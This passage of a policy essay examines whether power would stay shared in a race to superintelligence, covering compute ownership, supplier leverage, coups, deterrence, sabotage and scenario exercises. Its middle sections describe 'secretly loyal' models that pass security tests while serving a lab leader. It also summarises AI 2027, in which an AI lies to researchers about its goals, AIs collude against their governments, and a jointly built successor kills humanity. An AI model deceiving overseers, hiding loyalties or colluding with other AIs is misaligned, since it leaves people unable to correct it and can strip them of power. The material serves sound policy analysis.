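Together, these five used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Google as a whole owned about 5 million, or a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That implies a world total of about 20 million, of which the five developers used about 30 percent. Much of the remaining compute could in principle run open-weight models if a leading developer turned against everyone else.

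But a few American companies own most of those chips. Epoch AI calculated that the combined share of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle rose from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent, and their share had been falling.

The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts rented computing power at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Five percent of 20 million is also about 1 million, so renting might roughly double what Chinese companies can use. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* gives China a larger share, 15 percent against 75 percent for the United States, but those are shares of GPU cluster performance in May 2025.

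*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, November 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia, has computing power equivalent to 81,000 H100 chips, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye used satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then inferred from Huawei's sales which chips were probably inside. The site's estimated capacity is about 7 percent of that of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. By this estimate, Colossus 2 alone has roughly as much computing power as all Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025.

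### What the public scores miss

All the measured gaps in ability are between models that outsiders can test. Companies hold stronger models than they release, so the true gaps could be larger or smaller. Epoch infers from this that open-weight models may lag by more than four months, according to Tech Jack Solutions.

Companies rarely disclose how long they use a model internally before releasing it, but the wait can be long. For example, according to Epoch's table, OpenAI announced o3 on December 20, 2024, and released it almost four months later, on April 16, 2025. OpenAI must have had a working version before the announcement, though it may have changed the model before release.

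Such a delay is longer than the measured gap between the top three developers. Suppose one company releases each model as soon as it works, while a rival waits four months. If their public scores are equal, the rival is four months ahead. The company at the top of a public ranking may therefore not be the front-runner.

Outsiders also know little about how much AI already speeds up research inside the companies. Anthropic's figures measure the growing share of its research work that AI does, but not how much faster the work goes as a result.

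Public scores showed no acceleration up to April 2026. The top score on Epoch's index rose by about 15 points a year between September 2024 and August 2025, and by about 13 points a year from then until April. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, so even this steady progress took rapidly growing resources. But most of the increase in AI's share of Anthropic's research came after March, too late to have much effect on these scores.

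The measurements predate any explosive growth, which could turn even a two-month lead into a very large one. Close scores in 2026 make a shared outcome more likely than a large existing lead would, but they don't guarantee one.

### Who could cut off a front-runner

A front-runner depends on others for most of what it needs. The times in this table are rough judgments:

| What it needs | Who could withhold it | How soon it would hurt | Could advanced AI remove the dependence? |
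|---|---|---|---|
| **Electricity** | Utilities and governments | The same day, apart from backup power | Only with its own secure power supply |
| **Rented data centers** | Cloud companies and governments | Hours or days | Not directly, but money could |
| **Staff** | The employees | Days or weeks | Yes, perhaps early |
| **Capital** | Investors and lenders | Months | Yes, if AI earns enough |
| **New chips** | Chip companies and governments | Months to years | Slowly, because factories take time |
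| **Chip-making machines** | Their makers and governments | Years | Probably late |

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI. Google therefore supplies a direct competitor and could in principle hurt it within days by cutting off access, though Google would lose a large customer. Google DeepMind is harder to cut off because its parent owns so many chips. Anthropic was planning to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026. A company can therefore end its dependence on rented hardware by buying its own, without any breakthrough in AI.

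Chinese companies are losing access to rented computing power under a US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. The rule restricts their use of American chips in foreign data centers. Anyone supplying such a data center needs an export license if the data center offers Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 H100s, according to *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026).

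Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all foreign computing power. Its competitor Z.ai may have to delay its next flagship model into 2027. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) attributes both claims to unnamed people familiar with the matter. If they are right, losing foreign computing power can add six months to a developer's lag, about twice the measured lead among the top three.

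Z.ai also depended on the companies it was trying to catch. Part of its delay came from better American safeguards against distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's answers. A front-runner can therefore slow followers by restricting access to its models, even if it can't stop them from buying chips.

Export controls mostly restrict new shipments of chips. On May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that exporters need a license to send advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. But the guidance did not require legitimate data centers to stop using or servicing chips they already had, as the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026) explained.

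Losing access to new chips would still do an AI company serious damage within a year or two. The world's AI computing power grows 3.3-fold a year, and Nvidia supplies more than 60 percent of it, according to *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026). A company that had 10 percent of the total and could buy no more would have about 3 percent after a year and less than 1 percent after two.

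Huawei's difficulties show how long dependence on foreign chip technology can last. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Nvidia will produce about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026, and that Huawei will probably stay around four years behind until 2030. Huawei's chip manufacturer can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, and Chinese replacements are unlikely before 2030. Huawei also lacks fast memory, though Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. AI that did most of the engineering might shorten these delays, but somebody would still have to build and equip the factories.

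China has abundant electricity, and Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, describe how building power plants on an enormous scale could help it narrow the gap with the United States. OpenAI alone used 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for about 1.5 million homes. A government that wanted to stop a company of that size could find the power lines that supply it.

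Investors have strong influence over AI companies that can't yet pay for their own growth. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. The US government has much less financial influence. Segal compares the government's $3.3 billion for nondefense AI research in fiscal year 2025 with more than $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024. Investors would have less influence over a company if its AI earned enough to pay for the next data center.

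Staff could lose their influence even sooner than chip suppliers, because software can replace researchers without a new factory. A threat to resign like the one at OpenAI in 2023 may stop working while developers still depend on chips.

The dependence likely to last longest, on chip-making machines, is therefore also the one that would take longest to exploit. A foreign government that blocked sales of the machines could badly weaken a front-runner over several years. But if a software intelligence explosion took 17 months on chips the company already had, as in the earlier example, the embargo would have little effect until the explosion was over. Cutting off electricity or rented data centers would work soon enough, but if the company were American, mainly its own government and a few American suppliers could do that.

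## Who could still punish when power is shared

Close competition and dependence on suppliers make it more likely that power will be shared. Even then, a defector has reason to fear only people who would notice the betrayal, could still punish it and would want to. A partner can stop meeting any of these conditions while power stays divided among many companies and states.

### Employees and soldiers

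Nobody can carry out a coup alone. A few battalions have sometimes been enough when the rest of the army stayed in its barracks, but even those soldiers could refuse. Forethought argues that AI could remove this protection, even in established democracies.

A head of state could insist on military AI that puts the leader's orders above the law. Forethought expects armed forces to be careful with fully autonomous weapons, but thinks competition could rush them into using such weapons without adequate safeguards. Strikes would also lose their force, because AI could do the strikers' jobs. After a coup, the new ruler could replace even loyal supporters with AI and would then no longer have allies to fear.

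A lab leader could prepare a coup more quietly. If AI does most of the company's research, the leader could order it to make the next generation of models *secretly loyal*, so that they appear to serve the law and their users while working for the leader. Those models could pass the loyalty on to their successors without anyone else knowing. Military robots running on such models could pass every security test and later join the coup.

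Employees therefore matter as witnesses as well as workers. Suppose keeping a secret like this requires the help of 100 engineers, each with an independent 3 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is about 95 percent. If AI does most of the work and only five people need to know, the chance falls to about 14 percent.

For now, a plot to seize power would probably need many people. Even at Anthropic, where AI's share of the research has grown fast, people still did or closely supervised about three quarters of the work in August 2026. Soldiers will probably keep their influence longer than engineers, because replacing an army takes factories as well as software.

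AI could also make a coup harder. A robot that reliably follows the law would refuse an illegal order that a frightened soldier might obey. Forethought recommends that labs audit their models for secret loyalties and that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, so that a secret loyalty in one company's models can't spread to all of those systems. Employees could demand such rules now, while their resignations would still harm the labs.

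### Citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that citizens could lose their influence without a coup. People can punish a government or company openly by voting, striking or boycotting. Governments also look after their citizens because they need them to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. The need for educated workers and motivated soldiers gave states a reason to build schools and extend political rights.

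If AI does the work and its owners' profits fund the state, a government loses little by ignoring its people. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue. These states need less from their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. An AI-run police force could go further by predicting protests and stopping them before they had any effect.

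Boycotts would weaken for a related reason. Most households can withhold money from a company only because they earn wages. Labor's share of American output had been around 60 percent for over a century when Kulveit and colleagues wrote. If that share falls toward zero and governments don't redistribute the profits, consumers will have little money to withhold.

Competition speeds up the replacement of people by AI, which is a serious problem for the reply to the final-period argument. A company that insists on human decisions loses business to one that doesn't, and a state that relies on human officials and soldiers falls behind its rivals. Many evenly matched governments could therefore remain able to punish each other while no longer needing their citizens, who would have no way to punish them.

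The comparison with oil states isn't conclusive. Norway was a democracy when it found oil, and it stayed one. Strong institutions can apparently survive, at least for decades, when a government doesn't depend on its citizens for money. But Norway still needs Norwegians as soldiers, officials and workers, so it doesn't show what happens when a state doesn't need its citizens at all.

*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) raises another objection, pointing out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume, openly or not, that AI keeps improving without interruption. Voters might interrupt it while they still can. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development (*Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*, Reason, November 2026). The bill has not become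 law. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

The November midterm elections suggest that voters still have some influence over the AI industry. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, November 2026) judged that the industry's campaign groups did poorly, that pro-safety groups did well, and that strong AI laws had become much more likely. But it found that AI decided few races, and any new law would still need President Trump's signature. Elections are also slow. Americans next elect a Congress in November 2028, two years after the last vote, while the software explosion in the earlier example took about 17 months.

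### Rival labs

Competitors are well placed to catch a lab that cheats. They know roughly what a given amount of computing power can achieve, and they hire each other's engineers. They also gain from punishing the cheating lab, since they can win customers who no longer trust it or outbid it for chips and staff.

The same self-interest makes rival labs unreliable at protecting the public. If a lab secretly uses its best model to win a government contract, the losing bidders have good reason to expose it. But if it uses the model to block a safety law that all the labs dislike, its rivals benefit and will probably keep quiet or copy the method.

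Repeated dealings can even help labs cooperate against everyone else. Suppose five labs share 100 points of profit equally in each period by keeping prices high and staying silent about each other's misconduct. A lab that breaks ranks takes all 100 points once, and after that competition drives everyone's profit to zero. Collusion pays each lab if

20/(1 − d) ≥ 100

so it can last if the discount factor d is at least 0.8. With only two labs, 0.5 is enough. The folk theorem allows this outcome just as it allows an honest agreement on safety.

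Collusion is also harder to sustain when any period could be the last. If d is 0.85 but each period has a 10 percent chance of being the last, the effective discount factor is about 0.77. That is too low for the five labs to collude, but still high enough for two.

A merger removes a potential punisher. In the earlier example, a leader with an 80 percent chance of defeating each of five rivals had a 33 percent chance of defeating them all. If it first bought three of them, its chance of defeating the other two would be 64 percent. A competition authority that blocks such a merger may therefore do more to deter a power grab than a rival that promises to expose one.

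### The home state

The lab leader's own government has the strongest means of punishment, including police, courts and control over the electricity supply. It may also have the most to gain from cooperating with the leader. A president who wants to stay in office can offer the government's powers to a lab leader in exchange for help from the best AI.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) gives reasons to expect the US government and AI companies to grow closer. The government can buy strategically important AI from companies that remain independent, and it has already offered Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI military contracts worth up to $200 million. It may also become directly involved in the companies' work.

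A protector in government would lower the chance of success a leader needs for an attempt at decisive control to be worthwhile. With the starting numbers used earlier, that chance is about 14 percent. It falls to 2 percent if a friendly president ensures that failure brings only weak punishment. The president's help would probably also make success more likely.

A government consists of many people who can disagree. In 2026 federal judges reached opposite conclusions about the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic, and state attorneys general sued OpenAI without asking the White House. A lab leader who wins over the president still has to deal with courts, Congress and 50 state governments.

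Secrecy could keep these other parts of the government from acting in time. Patell and Guest expect the most worrying AI-derived weapons to fall under *special access programs*, the Defense Department's rules for its most sensitive secrets. The defense secretary can waive normal reporting on such a program and inform only a few senior members of Congress and their staff. Most legislators could then be unaware of a dangerous project that they have the legal power to stop.

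Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, see a similar danger in a national race to superintelligence. An AI strong enough to overpower other countries would also give the people who control it enormous power at home, and a race encourages the government to build it quickly and in secret. A state that built such an AI to defend its democracy could therefore lose that democracy to the people who control the AI.

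### Whether nuclear retaliation would survive

Foreign governments don't depend on the front-runner's courts or elections, and eight countries besides the United States have nuclear weapons. A country that can still deliver a few of them after being attacked can punish an invader even if it falls behind in AI.

A front-runner could try to take away its rivals' ability to punish it by destroying all their weapons at once, cutting their leaders off from their forces, or shooting down any weapons that survived. In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, security researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani said they expect each of these to remain very hard if AI progress is gradual.

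Submarines are the hardest target. They hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and radar hardly works through seawater. Some are so quiet that they have collided with each other. AI could combine faint signals from many sensors, but the other side could respond with decoys, jamming and quieter boats. Cutting off the leadership might not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may order a strike if Britain has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system to retaliate automatically.

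The attacker has to succeed almost completely at the first attempt. Suppose a country has 300 nuclear missiles and an attacker has an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each one. On average three survive, and the chance that none survive is about 5 percent. Nobody can rehearse such an attack, so a president would have to risk losing several cities on the basis of an AI system's untested prediction that the attack would work.

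Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that high costs have so far prevented a disarming strike, and that AI could remove that barrier by the mid-2030s. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, an attacker can add missiles for far less than a defender must spend to stop them. If AI-aided engineering cut the price of the interceptor to $100,000, stopping a missile would cost a tenth as much as building one. The country leading in AI could then also afford large fleets of radar satellites and underwater drones to track submarines.

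Missile defense would matter most when combined with a strong first strike. If interceptors stopped 90 percent of the surviving missiles in the example above, the chance that no missile got through would rise from about 5 percent to about 74 percent.

Pimpale expects costs to fall about tenfold, much less than the hundredfold fall in the interceptor example. Even tenfold is ambitious. At the two rocket companies Pimpale examines, research and administration make up roughly half to 70 percent of spending. If AI did all of that for free and nothing else changed, total costs would fall only two- or threefold. The rest of the reduction would have to come from cheaper parts and assembly. Pimpale thinks this is possible because the price of a part includes a lot of engineering and testing. A device that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost over $100,000, though its components may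 cost only a few thousand.

Whether a country could still punish an attacker depends heavily on how fast military technology advances. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* notes that progress used to be slow enough for rivals to protect their weapons in time. Even so, according to Winter-Levy, the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines for part of the Cold War, because the Soviet Union was slow to make them quieter. Lalwani says a sudden takeoff in AI could change their conclusion. A country that is behind in AI can build more launchers at first, but Pimpale warns that it will eventually lose that contest if each new launcher costs more than the leader spends to counter it.

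Even a country whose nuclear arsenal survives can use it to punish only some betrayals. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, note that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the United States would not risk its own cities over it. If deterrence holds, the winner of the AI race can't conquer a nuclear power, but it may win proxy wars anywhere. Nobody will start a nuclear war because a lab leader broke a promise to customers or rigged an election at home. Countries with neither nuclear weapons nor a committed nuclear-armed ally get little protection.

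### Sabotage before the lead is complete

If retaliation might fail once the leader has superintelligence, other states have a reason to act earlier. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the deterrence proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, is based on this idea. States would first secretly interfere with a dangerous project's training runs, then attack its data centers if necessary.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, compare this with seven features that make nuclear deterrence work. They think that AI sabotage lacks four of them and may lack the other three. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer many of these points:

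| Feature of nuclear deterrence | Does AI sabotage have it? | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear red line** | No | Fully automated AI research can serve as one |
| **Visible threat** | No | States can spy and agree on inspections |
| **Known attacker** | No | Sabotage works even if nobody knows who did it |
| **Weapons that survive a first strike** | Unclear | Unnecessary, because the saboteur acts first |
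| **Attack very likely to work** | Unclear | Data centers and chip supply chains are easy to damage today |
| **Weapons stay under control** | Unclear | The risk of losing control gives other states more reason to stop the project |
| **Both sides understand the rules** | No | Governments will learn as the danger becomes clearer |

The reply is convincing about attribution and surviving a first strike, which matter much less for preemptive sabotage than for retaliation. It is weaker on red lines and visibility. A company can automate its research gradually, and a rival government watching from outside can't easily tell whether 80 or 100 percent of it is automated. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal assumes.

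Another difficulty is that, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), leading projects would need to be secure enough to keep terrorists from stealing their models but insecure enough for foreign governments to watch and sabotage them. A front-runner that fears sabotage has every reason to improve its defenses beyond that narrow range. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that hardening a project would slow it down and warn others of its owner's intentions.

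Michael Mazarr, a strategist at RAND, doubts that the threat is credible. He argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. A country that reached superintelligence before the attack could also block it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can work without stopping a determined rival forever, by delaying the project and pushing the rival toward less dangerous methods.

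Rivals would sabotage a state because of what it can do, whether or not it has broken a promise, as with late economic denial. To reward restraint, they would have to tie their threats to conduct they could check, such as refusing inspections.

The protection may not last either. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that progress in hardware and algorithms will make any such regime temporary. If smaller data centers can eventually train equally dangerous models, a saboteur will have more targets and know less about where they are.

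### How prevention can start a war

Katzke and Futerman argue that an attack on a superintelligence project has to come before the project succeeds. A lead is decisive only if others can no longer deter its owner, so rivals who waited until then would be too late. People who want their country to race because victory would be decisive therefore also have to expect its rivals to consider an attack.

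A race would avoid this danger only if the rivals didn't understand what was at stake, didn't know about the project, or thought they could win. Katzke and Futerman consider secrecy unlikely, given how much equipment such a project needs. If the rivals think they can win, the race is close and the front-runner can't be sure of winning.

A simple formula shows when a worried state might attack. Let q be the chance that the front-runner gains decisive power, r the chance that it would then use that power to crush the state, and D the loss if it did. An attack that is certain to stop the project, but may lead to war, has an expected cost of W. The state attacks if

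qrD > W

With the invented values D = 100, W = 30, q = 0.5 and r = 0.8, the expected loss from waiting is 40, so the state attacks. If r were 0.5, the loss would be 25 and the state would wait. But if q then rose to 0.9 as the project neared completion, the loss would be 45, and the state would attack even though its trust in the front-runner had not changed.

Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that states would go this far. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it's hard to imagine either attacking the other over research that looks harmless. But the United States did risk nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a state would be especially likely to take such a risk if a rival's AI were clearly going through an intelligence explosion. Taiwan adds to the danger because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips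 and is already a possible cause of war between the two countries.

Mistakes could start a war even if neither side wanted one. Rendall and colleagues write that hidden cyberattacks could leave a country unaware that its own forces no longer work, so that both sides expect to win. Mazarr warns of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches for the other to cross a threshold that nobody can define.

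Foreign states can therefore punish a front-runner even if its lead would later protect it completely. But this punishment could be disastrous for everyone, and it would come before anyone knew whether the front-runner meant to abuse its lead.

### How a front-runner could prove its restraint

A front-runner that doesn't want to crush anyone has a strong interest in proving it. Doing so would lower r in the formula above. Hendrycks and Khoja think it can't, since Russia, for example, would not be reassured by American promises about superintelligence. Patell and Guest reply, in effect, that other states need only enough trust to make waiting look better than attacking, and perhaps only until they catch up.

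Patell and Guest identify two difficulties. A penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. A government that sincerely promises restraint now may also have different leaders or ambitions once it could dominate everyone.

Making a sacrifice in advance does little to show that a state is peaceful. Such a signal normally works because only a sincere state would make the sacrifice. Here, an aggressive state gains even more than a peaceful one from avoiding a preventive attack, because it is waiting for its chance to dominate, so it will give up at least as much to look harmless.

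A state with decisive power can't make a promise credible just by staking its reputation on it, either. Other countries usually punish broken promises in later dealings, but such a state may no longer care about those dealings, and its voters may not mind if it breaks a promise to an enemy. The same final-period problem therefore makes it harder for a leader to get others to believe a promise.

A deposit that the front-runner loses if it breaks its word would work better. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked someone, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

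The deposit would have to be very large. With the starting numbers used earlier, a successful attempt at control is worth 470 points and restraint is worth 100. If success were certain, the front-runner would prefer restraint only if an attempt meant losing more than 370 points. With a 50 percent chance of success, the loss would have to be more than 154 points, whether or not the attempt succeeded. A strong enough front-runner might also take the chips back, if it acted before the host could destroy them.

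The most reliable proof would be to make abuse impossible, for example with AI that refuses to help attack other countries or weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. But developers can't yet make AI refuse reliably, and the AI would also have to refuse to help build a successor without the same limits. Outsiders would have to confirm that there was no other powerful system in a secret data center. Patell and Guest don't expect any single measure to be enough and recommend combining several.

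Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, then spread out and protect their computing infrastructure so that either could still retaliate after an attack. The plan depends on superintelligence arriving in many small, uneven steps. If it arrives suddenly, a front-runner could pull ahead before anyone had tested its promises.

Labs could also agree not to get too far ahead. On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs limit how far AI may exceed human ability and raise those limits only after showing that their safeguards are adequate, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. If every lab kept to such limits, none could quietly raise its chance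 of decisive control above the break-even point.

An agreement like this needs something to measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Limiting perplexity would also push labs toward more reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful behavior and can make them more capable without making them better at predicting text. A lab could then stay within the perplexity limit while its best internal model pulled far ahead, and its rivals would have no breach to punish.

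## Scenario exercises and published probabilities

A race to superintelligence can happen only once, so nobody can count how often front-runners break their promises. Some researchers have instead asked people to act out such races, and others have published their own probabilities for how one would end.

### Forty-three simulated races

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about a race to advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what the game's three lead facilitators saw in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

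Players form four teams, two for governments (the United States and China) and two for technology companies such as Alphabet or Tencent. In each turn, which covers two years, every team picks two policy actions of almost any kind and divides its research effort among AI projects. Teams choose their moves in secret and can keep them secret afterwards. The facilitator then decides what happens, often with dice. The most advanced projects lead to "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A final dice roll determines whether each such system is safe.

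Most games had 8 to 12 players, who came from AI companies, insurers, think tanks, universities and student groups. In at least 39 of the 43 games, some players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

The companies nearly always raced when research was public. They stressed the importance of safety to governments but often neglected it until the end. Teams usually split into national blocs. The Chinese government and its company played almost as one team, while American companies sided with the US government but often acted without its knowledge.

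Power often stayed shared, because several teams reached the most advanced AI on the final turn. Theft of model weights or research secrets, one of the most common moves, helped keep them level. Late in the game, a bloc with better hackers could erase the other bloc's research lead. But the risk also rose as more teams had the technology, since one unsafe system was enough to cause a bad outcome.

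In "quite a few games", the bloc that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing. In around a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan, mainly to control its chip factories, and in a few games somebody used nuclear weapons. Most of these frequencies are impressions rather than counts, because the facilitators filled in a written record for only 17 of the games, so "quite a few" could mean 8 or 20.

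Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly. When one did, the facilitator could ask each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity cheated. Cheating was easier when the parties had put little work into verification. American elections also undid agreements, because a new president from the other party often dropped the old strategy. No team delayed its final system because of safety concerns, although the facilitators offered almost every team that choice.

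The attacks by losing blocs fit Katzke and Futerman's argument that rivals have to strike before a decisive project succeeds. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think the loser would be less likely to attack if a treaty already guaranteed its independence. They then ask what would stop the winner from breaking that treaty, which is the final-period problem again.

### How much the rules decide

Players know that the session will end in a few hours, so the game has a real final period, and theory predicts late cheating even in a game about trading wheat. Payne's language models also became far more aggressive when their games had a deadline. Facilitators could separate the effect of the deadline from that of the technology by playing on for several turns after the first team succeeds, or by letting dice decide when the session ends. If teams still cheated as often, the technology would be a better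 explanation than the deadline.

The rules also leave out most of those who might punish a lab leader. Courts, employees, investors and smaller countries have no team, and dice help to decide elections. Early versions included other teams, but those with no AI research and no legal power over it could do little and seldom changed the result. Their weakness may be realistic, or the game may only have lacked anything useful for them to do. The designers also made governments fall behind unless they acted early, so governments are slow in these games partly because of the rules.

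Many players rejected the idea that a single company could become rich enough to "capture the future". Gruetzemacher and colleagues think this could be sound judgment about markets or a failure of imagination, and they mention the East India Company as a precedent. Even if mistaken, this belief would restrain a lab leader who shared it, since few people gamble on something they consider impossible.

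But companies did well in these games without capturing anything. American firms often formed partnerships with their government in which the state provided military protection and the company kept the final say over whether to deploy its AI. A lab leader in that position can rely on much of the state's power to defend against punishment, with little state supervision.

### Two front-runners in *AI 2027*

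About 25 tabletop exercises also informed *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025). In the scenario, the fictional American company OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its domestic competitors. China has about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power, and in mid-2026 its best company, DeepCent, is about six months behind OpenBrain.

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's researchers later discover that their best AI has been lying to them about research that could expose its real goals. Company leaders and senior Defense Department officials have to decide whether to go back to a weaker model. China is only a few months behind by then, and the people making the decision would lose a lot of power by slowing down.

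In one ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain, a fictional American AI company, keeps racing China. The American and Chinese AIs become so powerful that a war between them would be very destructive, so they bargain. They persuade both governments to accept a jointly designed successor that is supposed to enforce the peace, but it serves the AIs' goals and kills humanity once people are in the way. In the other ending, OpenBrain slows down and makes a safer superintelligence, which a small committee controls. That system also makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart, against the Chinese government's interests.

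In the first ending, neither front-runner wins outright, and each has to take seriously the other's power to retaliate. The repeated game continues, but the players are now AIs, and the humans who started the race can no longer punish anyone. In the second ending, China similarly loses its protection because the AI that was supposed to represent it accepts a better offer, which is what Bruges had hoped Cologne would do.

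The two endings of *AI 2027* aren't necessarily equally likely. The team wrote the race ending first, then added the other to show a more hopeful path from roughly the same starting point. *AI 2027* compares its task to predicting how a third world war would go. The scenario is useful for finding situations that a model with two players and four payoffs would miss, such as a negotiator that changes sides, but it can't show how likely those situations are.

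### What the team has revised

In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), members of the team estimate that AI has progressed 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario. At 75 percent of the scenario's pace, by mid-2027 a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. In the scenario, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects in mid-2026, but the team sees no sign that this has happened. The team puts China about four months behind on Epoch AI's index but suspects that the true gap is larger.

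According to the update, OpenAI and Anthropic are also probably less secure than OpenBrain was at this stage of the story, when it could keep out criminal hackers and disloyal insiders. Weak security makes a long lead harder to keep, but it also makes dangerous models accessible to more people.

The forecast dates have moved a good deal. Lifland's median year for AI that matches top human experts went from 2033 in July 2025 to 2035 that November, according to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed*. The newest forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically possible, so they leave out a deliberate slowdown by governments, one of the main ways others could restrain a front-runner.

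In AI Futures Project's later story, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a single American company no longer dominates. OpenBrain enters 2027 with two strong competitors just one month behind. The team made this change because several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026. A reader's comment on the story says that after its treaty, the jointly built AI would enforce property rights by punishing violations with its own robot police. Punishment would then be very reliable, but no human would decide when to use it.

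The team's most recent scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, describes the future the team wants, in which the United States and China agree to a slowdown that each can verify and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a cautious decade. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the plan spreads the technology's power widely and keeps the process reversible. In stochastic-game terms, it tries to keep the world out of an absorbing state until people know more. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that under the plan, several companies in several countries would develop AI over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

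*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes Plan A as a proposal, not a prediction, so it does not count as a forecast of shared power. The team thinks the world is on course for something much worse. Power stays shared in the scenario because governments agree early on to keep it that way.

### Published probabilities

A few people have estimated the probabilities of different outcomes of the race. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), an essay for Forethought's newsletter, has the most detailed estimate, a 23 percent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. This assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that researchers solve alignment, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

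More than half of that risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and a democratic leader who allies with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8 percent, or roughly a third of the total. They are less likely mainly because a company's own government can see it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

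Another forecaster asks which nation will dominate instead of how many people will. He or she gives a two-thirds chance that the leading project tries to dominate and a one-third chance that it aims for shared power. Attempts to dominate avoid catastrophe a quarter of the time, and attempts to share power avoid it three quarters of the time. Multiplying these gives about 17 percent for one dominant nation and 25 percent for shared power. The remaining 58 percent is a catastrophe in which humanity is destroyed or loses control, often because a project neglected safety in its hurry.

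| Outcome | Probability | Does it assume solved alignment? |
|---|---|---|
| **Fewer than 25 people control the future** | 23% | Yes |
| **A company leader takes control without a head of government** | 8% (part of the 23%) | Yes |
| **One nation dominates** | 17% | No |
| **Several nations share power** | 25% | No |
| **Humanity is destroyed or loses control** | 58% | No |

The LessWrong post *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* is more pessimistic, giving a probability of more than 50 percent that current trends lead by default to stable autocracy. It relies on a simulation in which AI replaces workers faster than public awareness, legislation and elections can respond. The simulation suggests that the chance to intervene ends around 2027. The post predicts that it will be wrong in specific ways.

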